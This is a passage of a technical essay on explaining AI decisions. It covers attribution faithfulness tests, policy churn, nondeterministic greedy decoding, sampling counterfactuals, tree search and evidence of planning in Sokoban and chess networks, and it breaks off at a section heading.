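For longer answers, researchers usually attribute each generated token to the words of the prompt and then test the attributions by removing words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, attribute the next token's logit, but their test measures something else. It randomly blanks out words according to their attribution scores and measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens move. The measure is the Hellinger distance,

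H = √(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)²),

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after. It is zero if nothing changes and can be at most 1.

This distance doesn't show whether the model would write a different token. With two possible tokens, a move from probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40 gives a distance of about 0.26, but the first token is still more likely. A move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 gives a distance of only 0.014 but changes which token is more likely. An attribution would therefore score much higher on this test for finding the words behind the first change than for finding those behind the second.

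Huang and Chan did fix another problem by adjusting the scores so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. In an earlier version of the test, methods with high average scores kept more of the text and so seemed better at finding the words that sustain the output. On film reviews, one method kept 62 words on average and another 18. After the correction, most methods beat random scores only when more than about half the words remained. In the test that removes important words, the best average result for Mistral-7B was 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random scores. Huang and Chan suggest that models may need much of the context to do the task at all, or that the methods rank the most important words badly.

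Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, test attributions by deleting the prompt's sentences one at a time, starting with those ranked most important, and measuring the probability of the original output. A good attribution should make this probability fall quickly. Their method also credits prompt sentences that influenced the answer through text the model had already written. It did better than the standard approach in all of these tests, by 11% on average on two of the datasets and 16% on the third.

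The probability of the original output is closer to the decision than a distance over all tokens, because it concerns what the model wrote. But it can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing what greedy decoding would produce, and the test doesn't check what the model would write instead. The method also sets negative attributions to zero, because carrying them through several steps made the results unstable. A sentence that favoured a rival answer therefore gets an attribution of zero, which removes part of the information needed to explain why the model chose one answer over another.

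Attributions can also agree with the effects of deletion for the most important words but not for the rest. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared Integrated Gradients scores with the measured effects of editing tokens in two models. In a sample of ten responses per model, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper's tentative explanation is that most tokens have such low scores that noise dominates.

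## Repeated runs, near-ties and random draws

A model that follows argmax should make the same choice every time it gets the same input. In practice, a tiny change to the network can alter the choice, and so can adding the same numbers in a different order. This mostly happens when the action gap is close to zero, meaning the top two options are nearly tied. A model that samples can choose differently even when its scores are identical from run to run.

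### One update during training

Each learning update slightly adjusts the weights of an agent's network. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the greedy (argmax) action in states from the agent's stored experience. Across 15 Atari games, it changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN agents and about 6% for R2D2 agents. They also asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the true figure for a typical agent is about one.

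Late in training, when the agents' game scores had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions. Scores can stay the same because the choice of action often doesn't matter, for example while a character is falling. However, most switches were between actions that can have different effects.

Small action gaps partly explain the churn. A learning rule proposed by Bellemare and colleagues, which widens these gaps, reduced churn substantially. Churn also fell sharply when the agent could adjust only a linear function instead of a deep network. In a deep network, an update based on a few dozen moves can alter the action values in every state.

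At the two-way junction in *Ms. Pac-Man*, left scores 10.0 and right 9.8. Suppose an update changes the ghost's effect on right from −0.5 to −0.25. Right then scores 10.05, so the program turns right. The update doesn't change an attribution of Q(left). In an attribution of Q(left) − Q(right), the ghost contributes +0.5 before the update and +0.25 after, and the pellet contributes −0.3 both times. Comparing the before and after attributions of this difference explains why the choice changed, but neither would show that the next update might reverse it again.

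Churn can help an agent learn by making it try different actions. In many games, DoubleDQN did well without any deliberately random moves, but its performance often collapsed when Schaul and colleagues removed most of the churn as well. An action during training is therefore weak evidence of a lasting preference. A finished agent no longer changes, but some of its choices would have been different if training had stopped one update earlier.

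### A chess program with too many ways to win

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to play chess without searching ahead. A network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. The largest network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people, but the programs sometimes failed to make progress in positions they had nearly won.

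The networks learned from win percentages calculated by Stockfish, and the researchers recorded every forced checkmate as 100%, however many moves it took. In one game, a program could have forced mate in three moves but played a line that took five. On its next turn, it could have switched to another line, because it had no record of its earlier moves. Such programs sometimes drew or lost games they should have won.

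Attributing the chosen move's score would highlight what makes the position winning, which is much the same for every winning move. Attributing the difference between the two mating moves' scores could be faithful to the network and still give no chess reason for the choice. Training did not reward one mate more than the other, so the difference probably comes from small errors in the network's estimates.

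Ruoss and colleagues got around the problem by consulting Stockfish. If the top five moves all score above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the one that Stockfish ranks highest. In those positions, the network's scores explain why the program consulted Stockfish, but not why it chose one of the five moves over the others.

### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model's greedy choice can change even when the weights and the prompt stay the same. In an experiment for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, which means greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's place of birth, where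 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The logits for one user's prompt can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, a deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a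 deterministic mode for another widely used program.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They compared number formats including BF16, a common 16-bit format that stores two or three significant digits, and FP32, a 32-bit format that stores about seven. For one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, the 12 setups produced diverging answers to over 90% of the problems in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32.

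The two groups disagree about part of the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the processor. Thinking Machines Lab replies that the operations in a language model's forward pass normally give identical results when the batch is identical. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result each time. The experiments are compatible because Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and hardware between runs.

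Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, looked at the action gap at the point where two answers diverge. They ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, and between 49% and 100% of the answers differed, depending on the model and task. With one small model, 59 of 100 answers to mathematics questions differed. In 30 of those 59, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 where the gap was measured. In such a tie, the token's place in the software's list usually determines which token is chosen.

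Rounding errors built up through the network's layers to a similar extent whether or not the token changed. Whether it changed depended on the gap between the top two logits. The median gap was about 0.00001 where answers diverged and about 5.9 in comparable cases where they agreed. The margin condition predicts this, since small errors can change only close choices. Du and colleagues then recalculated the final logits in FP32 whenever the top two were within 0.001. This affected roughly 1% of tokens and raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor. It is only a partial remedy, and it stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more.

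### Attributions in a near-tie

When the Feynman answers diverged, every run had the same prompt and the same 102 tokens of text, so no word in that text can explain why eight runs wrote "New York City" and the rest wrote "Queens". One could trace the difference to rounding in a particular layer, but that would describe the computer's arithmetic, not how the model uses the prompt.

An attribution can still explain why both continuations scored so highly. A place of birth should come next in the sentence, so an attribution of the difference between "Queens" and an unlikely token such as "therefore" should highlight the words that make a birthplace likely. An attribution of the difference between the two continuations can show which words favour each, but these contributions will nearly cancel out. If the remainder is smaller than the attribution's own error, the attribution can't reliably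 show even which continuation scored higher.

Tests that remove words and check whether the choice changes can exaggerate a word's importance when two options are nearly tied. If their logits differ by 0.0002, removing any word that favours the winner by more than that will change the choice. Dozens of words may meet that condition, including some with almost no influence. One safeguard is to run the unedited prompt at several batch sizes, record how much the logit difference varies, and ignore any effect no larger than that variation.

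The attribution may also come from a different run than the decision. Computing gradients or removing words usually means running the model again, often with another batch size or number format. In a near-tie, the second run may score the other token higher, and the attribution would then explain a choice the model didn't originally make. The simplest precaution is to save the original logits and check that the second run reproduces the original token.

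### The odds between two sampled options

When a model samples, the softmax formula gives the probabilities of any two options a and b. Both have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides them:

pₐ / p_b = exp(zₐ / T) / exp(z_b / T) = exp((zₐ − z_b) / T).

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log(pₐ / p_b) = (zₐ − z_b) / T.

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of a against b. It equals the difference between the two logits divided by the temperature T, and no other option affects it. Dividing every credit in an attribution of the logit difference by T therefore gives an attribution of the log-odds.

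If the program uses its action values as logits, the logit for turning left at the two-way junction is 0.2 higher than the logit for the other action. The probability of turning left is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 / T)). Without the ghost, the logit for turning left is 0.3 lower than the other.

| Temperature | Chance of left | Chance of left without the ghost | Effect of the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
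| 2 | 52% | 46% | 6 points |
| 1 | 55% | 43% | 12 points |
| 0.1 | 88% | 5% | 83 points |

The ghost's credit for the difference is +0.5 in all three rows. At a temperature of 0.1, the ghost accounts for most of the program's left turns, but at a temperature of 2, the program turns left almost as often without it. An explanation of a sampled choice should therefore include the temperature and the resulting probabilities.

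It also takes many runs to identify the favourite by observation when the odds are nearly even. At a temperature of 2, it would take about 1,600 turns for the program's 2.5-point lead over an even split to be twice the standard error. At a temperature of 1, about 400 turns would be enough.

The formula can also be used to calculate logit differences from probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another run on the same question. At a temperature of 1, the logit for "know" was therefore 0.125 higher than the logit for "have" in the first run and about 0.0002 lower in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could have removed the entire lead of "know".

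Averages over many questions can hide how much individual answers vary. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models 240 arithmetic problems, using greedy decoding and three temperatures up to 1. Mixtral-8x7B got between 30.1% and 30.4% right at every setting. Grover measured consistency by how much overall accuracy varied between runs, which would not show whether the model solved different problems in different runs.

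### Options that sampling removes

Top-k and top-p sampling leave the odds between the remaining options unchanged, because rescaling multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. A removed option cannot be drawn, even if its logit is only slightly below that of a kept option.

With k = 2, the toy customer-support agent can look up the order (logit 2.5) or escalate the case (1.35), but it never asks for clarification (1.0). Suppose the customer adds a vague sentence that raises the logit for clarification to 1.4 and leaves the other two unchanged. Clarification then replaces escalation on the shortlist, so at a temperature of 1 the agent asks for clarification 25% of the time and never escalates.

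The logit for escalating is still 1.35, and still 1.15 below the logit for looking up the order, so attributing either that logit or the difference would show no effect of the new sentence. Explaining why the agent stopped escalating requires comparing escalation with clarification, which replaced it on the shortlist, even if the agent actually looked up the order.

With top-p sampling, the temperature can affect which options remain. If p is 0.9, the toy agent keeps three options at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the first two have a combined probability of about 0.96, so the agent drops clarification even though the logits haven't changed. This assumes the software applies the temperature before the top-p cutoff, as in Hydari and Iqbal's formulas.

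### Explaining the less likely result

At a temperature of 1, the program at the two-way junction turns right 45% of the time, although left has the higher score. Philosophers have long asked whether anything explains a chance event, and the same question applies to any particular right turn.

In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causes. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver. They may have made the crash inevitable or only much more probable, so even a chance event can have an explanation.

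Lewis treated the question of why one thing happened *rather than another* differently. Answering it requires a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative, had that happened instead. A chance process has no such cause, because everything that led up to the actual result would also have led up to the other one. On this view, describing the junction and its scores can explain why the program turned right, but not why it turned right rather than left.

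Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise. He argues that if we can explain chance events at all, we can also explain why one happened rather than another. The pellet example makes this plausible. The program turns right 45% of the time with the pellet, but would do so only 38% of the time without it. The pellet raised the odds of right against left, so it seems to be part of the reason the program turned right rather than left, even though it didn't guarantee the turn.

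Percival (1999) argues in *The Explanation of Chance Events* that a chance event can have a substantial explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason. Elzein, writing later about free will, describes significant controversy over whether contrastive explanations require determinism.

For a model that samples, we can answer Hitchcock's version of the question by attributing the logit difference to the features. For right against left, the pellet contributes +0.3 and the ghost −0.5. Overall, the features made left more likely, but the program turned right anyway. An explanation that mentioned only the pellet would misleadingly make the less likely turn look like the expected one.

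Lewis's objection depends on the draw being pure chance, but in most AI systems the draw is only pseudo-random. If someone records the number drawn, they can include it among the causes, which then fully determine the choice.

### Replaying a draw

Sampling software commonly divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the options, giving each a length equal to its probability. It then draws a number u between 0 and 1 and takes the option whose interval contains u. Statisticians call this *inverse-CDF sampling* because the cumulative distribution function gives the ends of the intervals. At the two-way junction, left gets 0 to 0.55 and right gets 0.55 to 1. A draw of 0.60 makes the program turn right, and the same scores and u will always produce the same turn.

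Hydari and Iqbal extend this argument to whole texts. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt, decoding settings and random numbers, and their arithmetic is identical, they choose the same first token. They then have the same text when they choose the second, and so on to the end. A seed, the number that starts the random sequence, fixes only the draws. Rounding differences can still change the choice if u is very close to the boundary between two options.

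The *Gumbel-max* method gives the same probabilities in another way. The software draws a separate number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each option, converts it into noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and takes the option with the highest total

zᵢ / T + gᵢ.

To see why this works, let λᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) and tᵢ = −log(uᵢ) / λᵢ. Taking the logarithm of tᵢ shows that −log tᵢ = zᵢ / T + gᵢ, so the highest total belongs to the option with the smallest tᵢ. Each tᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate λᵢ. Option a comes first with probability

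∫₀^∞ λₐ exp(−λₐt) · Πⱼ≠ₐ exp(−λⱼt) dt = λₐ / Σⱼ λⱼ,

which is the softmax probability of a.

Once the noise is recorded, sampling is argmax with an extra term, so the methods for explaining argmax choices apply again. Suppose the noise at the two-way junction was 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right, with a temperature of 1. Right then scores 10.7 and left scores 10.1. Right's lead of 0.6 is the sum of −0.5 from the ghost, +0.3 from the pellet and +0.8 from the noise. Without the pellet, right would still lead by 0.3, so the pellet was not decisive on this occasion. With equal noise for both options, the program would have turned left.

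### Two samplers, two answers

Recording the random draw also lets us ask what the model would have done with a different input but the same draw. Inverse-CDF sampling and Gumbel-max give equivalent answers when there are two options and their random numbers are suitably matched, but they can disagree when there are three or more.

At the three-way junction, left scores 10.0, right 9.8 and up 9.5. Suppose the program samples at a temperature of 1 and goes right. Would it still have gone right if another ghost in the left corridor had lowered left's score to 8.0? With inverse-CDF sampling, the intervals are as follows:

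| Option | Original interval | Interval with the new ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0–0.41 | 0–0.09 |
| Right | 0.41–0.75 | 0.09–0.61 |
| Up | 0.75–1 | 0.61–1 |

If u was 0.70, the program originally went right but would have gone up with the new ghost. This is odd, because the ghost changes nothing about right or up, and even raises the probability of right from 34% to 52%. The choice changes only because the intervals have moved.

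With Gumbel-max, suppose the recorded noise was 0.1 for left, 0.9 for right and 0.4 for up:

| Option | Score | Noise | Original total | Total with the new ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Right | 9.8 | 0.9 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Up | 9.5 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The program still goes right. No other noise could have given a different answer, since right had already beaten up and the ghost only made left worse. In general, suppose option a won originally and option b wins after a change in the logits from z to z′. Then

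zₐ / T + gₐ ≥ z_b / T + g_b and z′_b / T + g_b > z′ₐ / T + gₐ.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves z′_b − z′ₐ > z_b − zₐ. The choice can therefore switch from a to b only if z_b has risen relative to zₐ. Oberst and Sontag described this property in 2019 and called it counterfactual stability. In 2024, two groups, Ravfogel and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues, applied Gumbel-max to language models to ask how a particular text would have continued if the model or the text had been changed.

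Stability is a good reason to prefer Gumbel-max, but it doesn't prove that the Gumbel-max answer is true of a given system. If the software used inverse-CDF sampling, repeating the calculation with the same u would make the program choose up. But that result depends on the order in which the options are listed. If the order is up, left, right, a draw of 0.70 gives right both before and after the change.

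The probabilities are the same under both methods, so no number of ordinary runs can show which one a system uses. Someone who has only the outputs must assume one. Giving the new probabilities is often safer, because they don't depend on the sampler. With the extra ghost, the program would go right 52% of the time, up 39% and left 9%.

### Where differences between runs come from

Language models increasingly work as agents that look up information and use other software. Two runs of such an agent can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with sampling. Hydari and Iqbal separate the sources as follows:

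| Source of variation | Examples | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature, shortlist, random draw | Save the settings and the state of the random number generator |
| Serving | Batch size, number format, model version | Control the hardware and software; a seed is not enough |
| Context | Retrieved documents, memory, list of tools | Save and reuse the exact text the model received |
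| Control software | Retries, time limits, checks on the output | Keep the same version, rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | Databases, web pages, the clock | Use recorded responses |

Suppose a customer-support agent looks up an order on Monday but escalates the same complaint on Tuesday. If the agent retrieved a different refund policy on Tuesday, the model had different inputs, and an attribution to the policy text may explain the change. If a time limit expired and the control software escalated the case by itself, the model's logits don't explain the escalation. If the inputs were identical and only the random draw differed, the logits explain how likely each action was, and the recorded draw explains which one the agent took.

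To find out which of these happened, one can first compare the exact text the model received on the two days. If the text was the same, one can replay Monday's draws with Tuesday's settings. If this produces Monday's action, the different draws caused the change. If not, one can next check for rounding differences or a change in the model. This works only if someone saved the necessary records. Users of commercial services often can't control the batch size or even know that the provider has updated the model.

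Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, add two sources of uncertainty: the wording of the prompt and the reader's interpretation of the answer. They argue that an analysis must state which sources it holds fixed and which it varies. It must also state what counts as the same result. For example, "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" are different texts but the same answer.

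How serious the differences between runs appear depends on what is compared and on the type of task. When Du and colleagues ran one Qwen model in two number formats on a set of programming tasks, only 26.2% of the programs were identical, but in 97.6% of cases both programs passed their tests or both failed. On mathematics problems, however, 19% of the model's final answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

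## Choices that depend on several steps ahead

The value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so two agents in the same position can value the same action differently.

Suppose the *Ms. Pac-Man* program can turn right and eat a dot worth 10 points, or turn left into an empty corridor. The left corridor ends at another junction, where going up leads to fruit worth 50 points and going down leads to nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 and nothing else to collect, turning right is worth 10. Turning left is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 if the program will go up at the next junction, and 0 if it will go down. The program therefore turns left now if it will go up at the next junction, and right otherwise.

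An attribution of Q(left) − Q(right) could correctly highlight the fruit and the dot, but both programs have the same fruit and dot on their screens. They turn in different directions because of a later move, which is not an input that an attribution can highlight.

### Recording the future an agent expects

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) explains a choice by the states the agent expects to reach. Alongside each action value, the agent learns a *belief map* H(s,a), which lists how often it expects to take each action in each state from then on, with later visits discounted. For the program that goes up, the map for turning left contains 1 for the left turn and 0.9 for going up at the next junction. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the action value, 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45.

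The map matches the value because the agent learns both in the same way. In Q-learning, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′ makes the update

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s′,a*)],

where α is the learning rate and a* is the action with the highest value in s′. The update for the map is

H(s,a) ← (1 − α) H(s,a) + α [1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a*)],

where 1(s,a) is a map with a single 1 at the pair (s,a). Multiplying the maps in this line by the rewards turns 1(s,a) into r and each H into the matching Q, which gives the Q-learning update. If H and Q both start at zero, they match at the start and after every update. The proof assumes that the state and action fix the reward.

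Each value is a sum over future events, so the difference between two values can be split up by event. In the example, Q(left) − Q(right) = 35, made up of +45 for the fruit and −10 for the dot. This explains the choice of left over right by predicted events, whereas the attributions in earlier sections explain it by what is on the screen.

Yau and colleagues argue that, in general, it is impossible to work out from action values after training which future steps an agent expects to take. In their example, an agent moves up or down twice. Up-up and down-down both earn 2, and the two mixed routes earn 1. After training, both first moves have a value of 2. Either of the best routes would produce that value, so it doesn't show which one the agent expects to follow.

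This is weaker evidence for belief maps than it may seem, because someone with all the action values and a simulator could run the agent forward and see that after going up it goes up again, and after going down it goes down again. Only the first choice would remain unexplained, and that is a tie the agent breaks arbitrarily. The better argument for belief maps is that they record the experience the agent learned from, which can differ from what will happen. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Its map showed that it overestimated the risk of going bust if it took another card, which explains why it stopped early. Simulated games use the true odds, so they wouldn't show this overestimate.

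The maps are much larger than the set of action values, since n pairs of states and actions have n action values but n² map entries. For larger problems, a second network can estimate the map, but because its weights start out random, the proof that the map and the values match no longer holds. The experiments covered three small tasks: blackjack, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a simulated taxi.

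### How a search chooses a move

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, examines possible futures before each move. Its network takes a position and outputs a *prior*, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value estimate. The program uses both in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which *AlphaViT* (2024) divides into four steps:

1. *Select.* From the current position, follow the most promising move at each turn until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree.
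2. *Expand and evaluate.* Add that position to the tree and run the network on it to get its priors and value.
3. *Back up.* For every move on the path, add 1 to its visit count N, add the new value to its running total W, and recalculate its average value Q = W / N.
4. *Play.* After a set number of such simulations, play the move with the most visits from the current position.

In the first step, the most promising move is the one with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a). *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) gives the second term as

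U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where P is the prior and c is a constant. U is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. As visits accumulate, U shrinks and Q matters more.

Suppose a chess program can capture a knight or castle. The network gives the capture a prior of 0.7 and castling 0.3. It rates the position after the capture at +0.4, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. But the opponent can reply by trapping the program's queen, so every later simulation of the capture returns −0.6. Every simulation of castling returns +0.2. With c = 1, an average value of 0 for untried moves and the first simulation going to the move with the higher prior, ten simulations run as follows:

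| Simulation | Q + U for capture | Q + U for castling | Move tried | Value returned | Visits: capture, castling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | capture | +0.4 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | capture | −0.6 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.42 | castling | +0.2 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.46 | castling | +0.2 | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | castling | +0.2 | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.37 | capture | −0.6 | 3, 3 |
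| 7 | 0.16 | 0.38 | castling | +0.2 | 3, 4 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | castling | +0.2 | 3, 5 |
| 9 | 0.23 | 0.34 | castling | +0.2 | 3, 6 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.33 | castling | +0.2 | 3, 7 |

The program castles, although the network alone would have captured the knight. Attribution applied to the priors might show that the network gave the capture a probability of 0.7 because the knight was undefended. That would correctly explain an input to the search, but not why the program castled.

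Rerunning the search with different numbers shows what decided the move. If both priors are 0.5, the capture still gets 3 visits and castling gets 7. If the queen trap is removed, so that the capture always returns +0.4, the capture gets 8 visits and castling gets 2. The program therefore castled because of the queen trap, a reply that was never played in the game.

The move the program plays also depends on the number of simulations. After three simulations, the capture leads by two visits to one, so the program would play it, even though its average value is −0.1 and castling's is +0.2. An explanation of the search's own value estimates can therefore also point to a move the program doesn't play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that *AlphaZero* ran 800 simulations per move during training and then chose its move at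 random, in proportion to the visits. When its developers evaluated its strength, it played the most visited move instead.

The prior still has some influence after many simulations. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that the moves' shares of visits closely track the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards high action values and penalises departures from the prior. When two moves have nearly the same value, an attribution of the prior may therefore explain much of the choice.

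Gradient methods don't work well on the visit counts, just as they don't on a single argmax choice, but perturbation does if one reruns the whole search and not just the network. The AlphaZero paper lists 40 milliseconds for a chess search of 800 simulations, so removing 30 pieces one at a time would take about 1.2 seconds. This would show which pieces the move depends on, but someone would still have to look at the tree to find out that the reason was a trapped queen.

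### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Some networks seem to plan without an external search program. Researchers have studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies have a memory that carries over from move to move, and they pass each observation through the same three layers three times before acting.

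Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on an agent's internal values. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, as expected if the agent used the time to improve a plan.

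To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a direction of travel to the first square of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in 200 levels of each type, with edits in each of the network's three layers.

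| Plan edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits gave a direction for only one square of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. This is good evidence that the stored path controls later moves, but weaker evidence about why the agent normally takes the short route. The researchers blocked that route again at every step, which doesn't show that the agent had compared the two lengths. The random probes also sent the agent along the long path in roughly 30% of cases, though results varied greatly between probes.

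Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read a similar agent's plan without probes. Each of the network's channels is a grid of numbers that matches the board. In many channels, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative numbers at obstacles then spread back along a blocked path and erase it, which lets another path replace it.

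The researchers changed these numbers in 10,000 game situations and counted how often the agent took the new action they were aiming for. Changing the channels for box movements worked 86.3% of the time, and changing those for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time. The second figure is lower because the agent's own path matters only when it isn't pushing a box. Changing the channels that hold just the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but this result is the least informative because the change amounts to replacing the decision after the network has made it.

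Another experiment tested how much the plan matters over whole levels by erasing, at each step, what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps. The rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when the researchers erased the other 37 channels instead, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. The agent therefore relies heavily on paths it worked out earlier, which an attribution to the current screen would miss. Neither study measured what share of ordinary moves would have been different without a stored plan, since many moves in Sokoban are obvious from the current position.

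### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the search and studied the network's move probabilities alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has one winning line: the player's first move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move, which they call the third move.

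The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers used activation patching to replace one square's numbers with those from a slightly altered board. In one middle layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Apart from that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, replacing the numbers for the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

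They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting a single number in that head to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe could also read the third move's destination from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

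These measurements show that information about a later move affects the probability of the current one, but they don't show how often it changes which move the network chooses. If a move's log-odds fall by 1.88, a move at 50% drops to 13%, and the network would probably choose another. A move at 95% drops to 74%, and the network would still choose it. Jenner and colleagues note that they selected difficult positions and followed only one line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives.

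Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as would be expected if the network weighs the two lines against each other. Cruz also found weaker effects from moves as far ahead as the seventh. The results varied greatly with the type of position, and Cruz could not tell whether the network was planning or had learned very sophisticated patterns.

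Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead from the earlier study were all present in these "forgotten" puzzles, though somewhat weaker. In a subset where look-ahead was active and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the single attention number removed that move from first place in 29.9% of cases.

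In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimated chance of winning was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. An explanation based on these estimates would therefore justify the right move instead of the one the network played. When the researchers ran the tree search used in training, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average. The network's choices in these positions therefore need different explanations with and without search, even though the weights are the same.

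Sandmann and colleagues think the last layers favour safe play too strongly. Many of the forgotten solutions involve sacrificing a piece, and the network often played a quiet move instead. To test this, they shifted the internal values so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved. These results support their explanation for many of the failures, but they don't show exactly how the last layers override the right move.

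### Planned words and resampled reasoning

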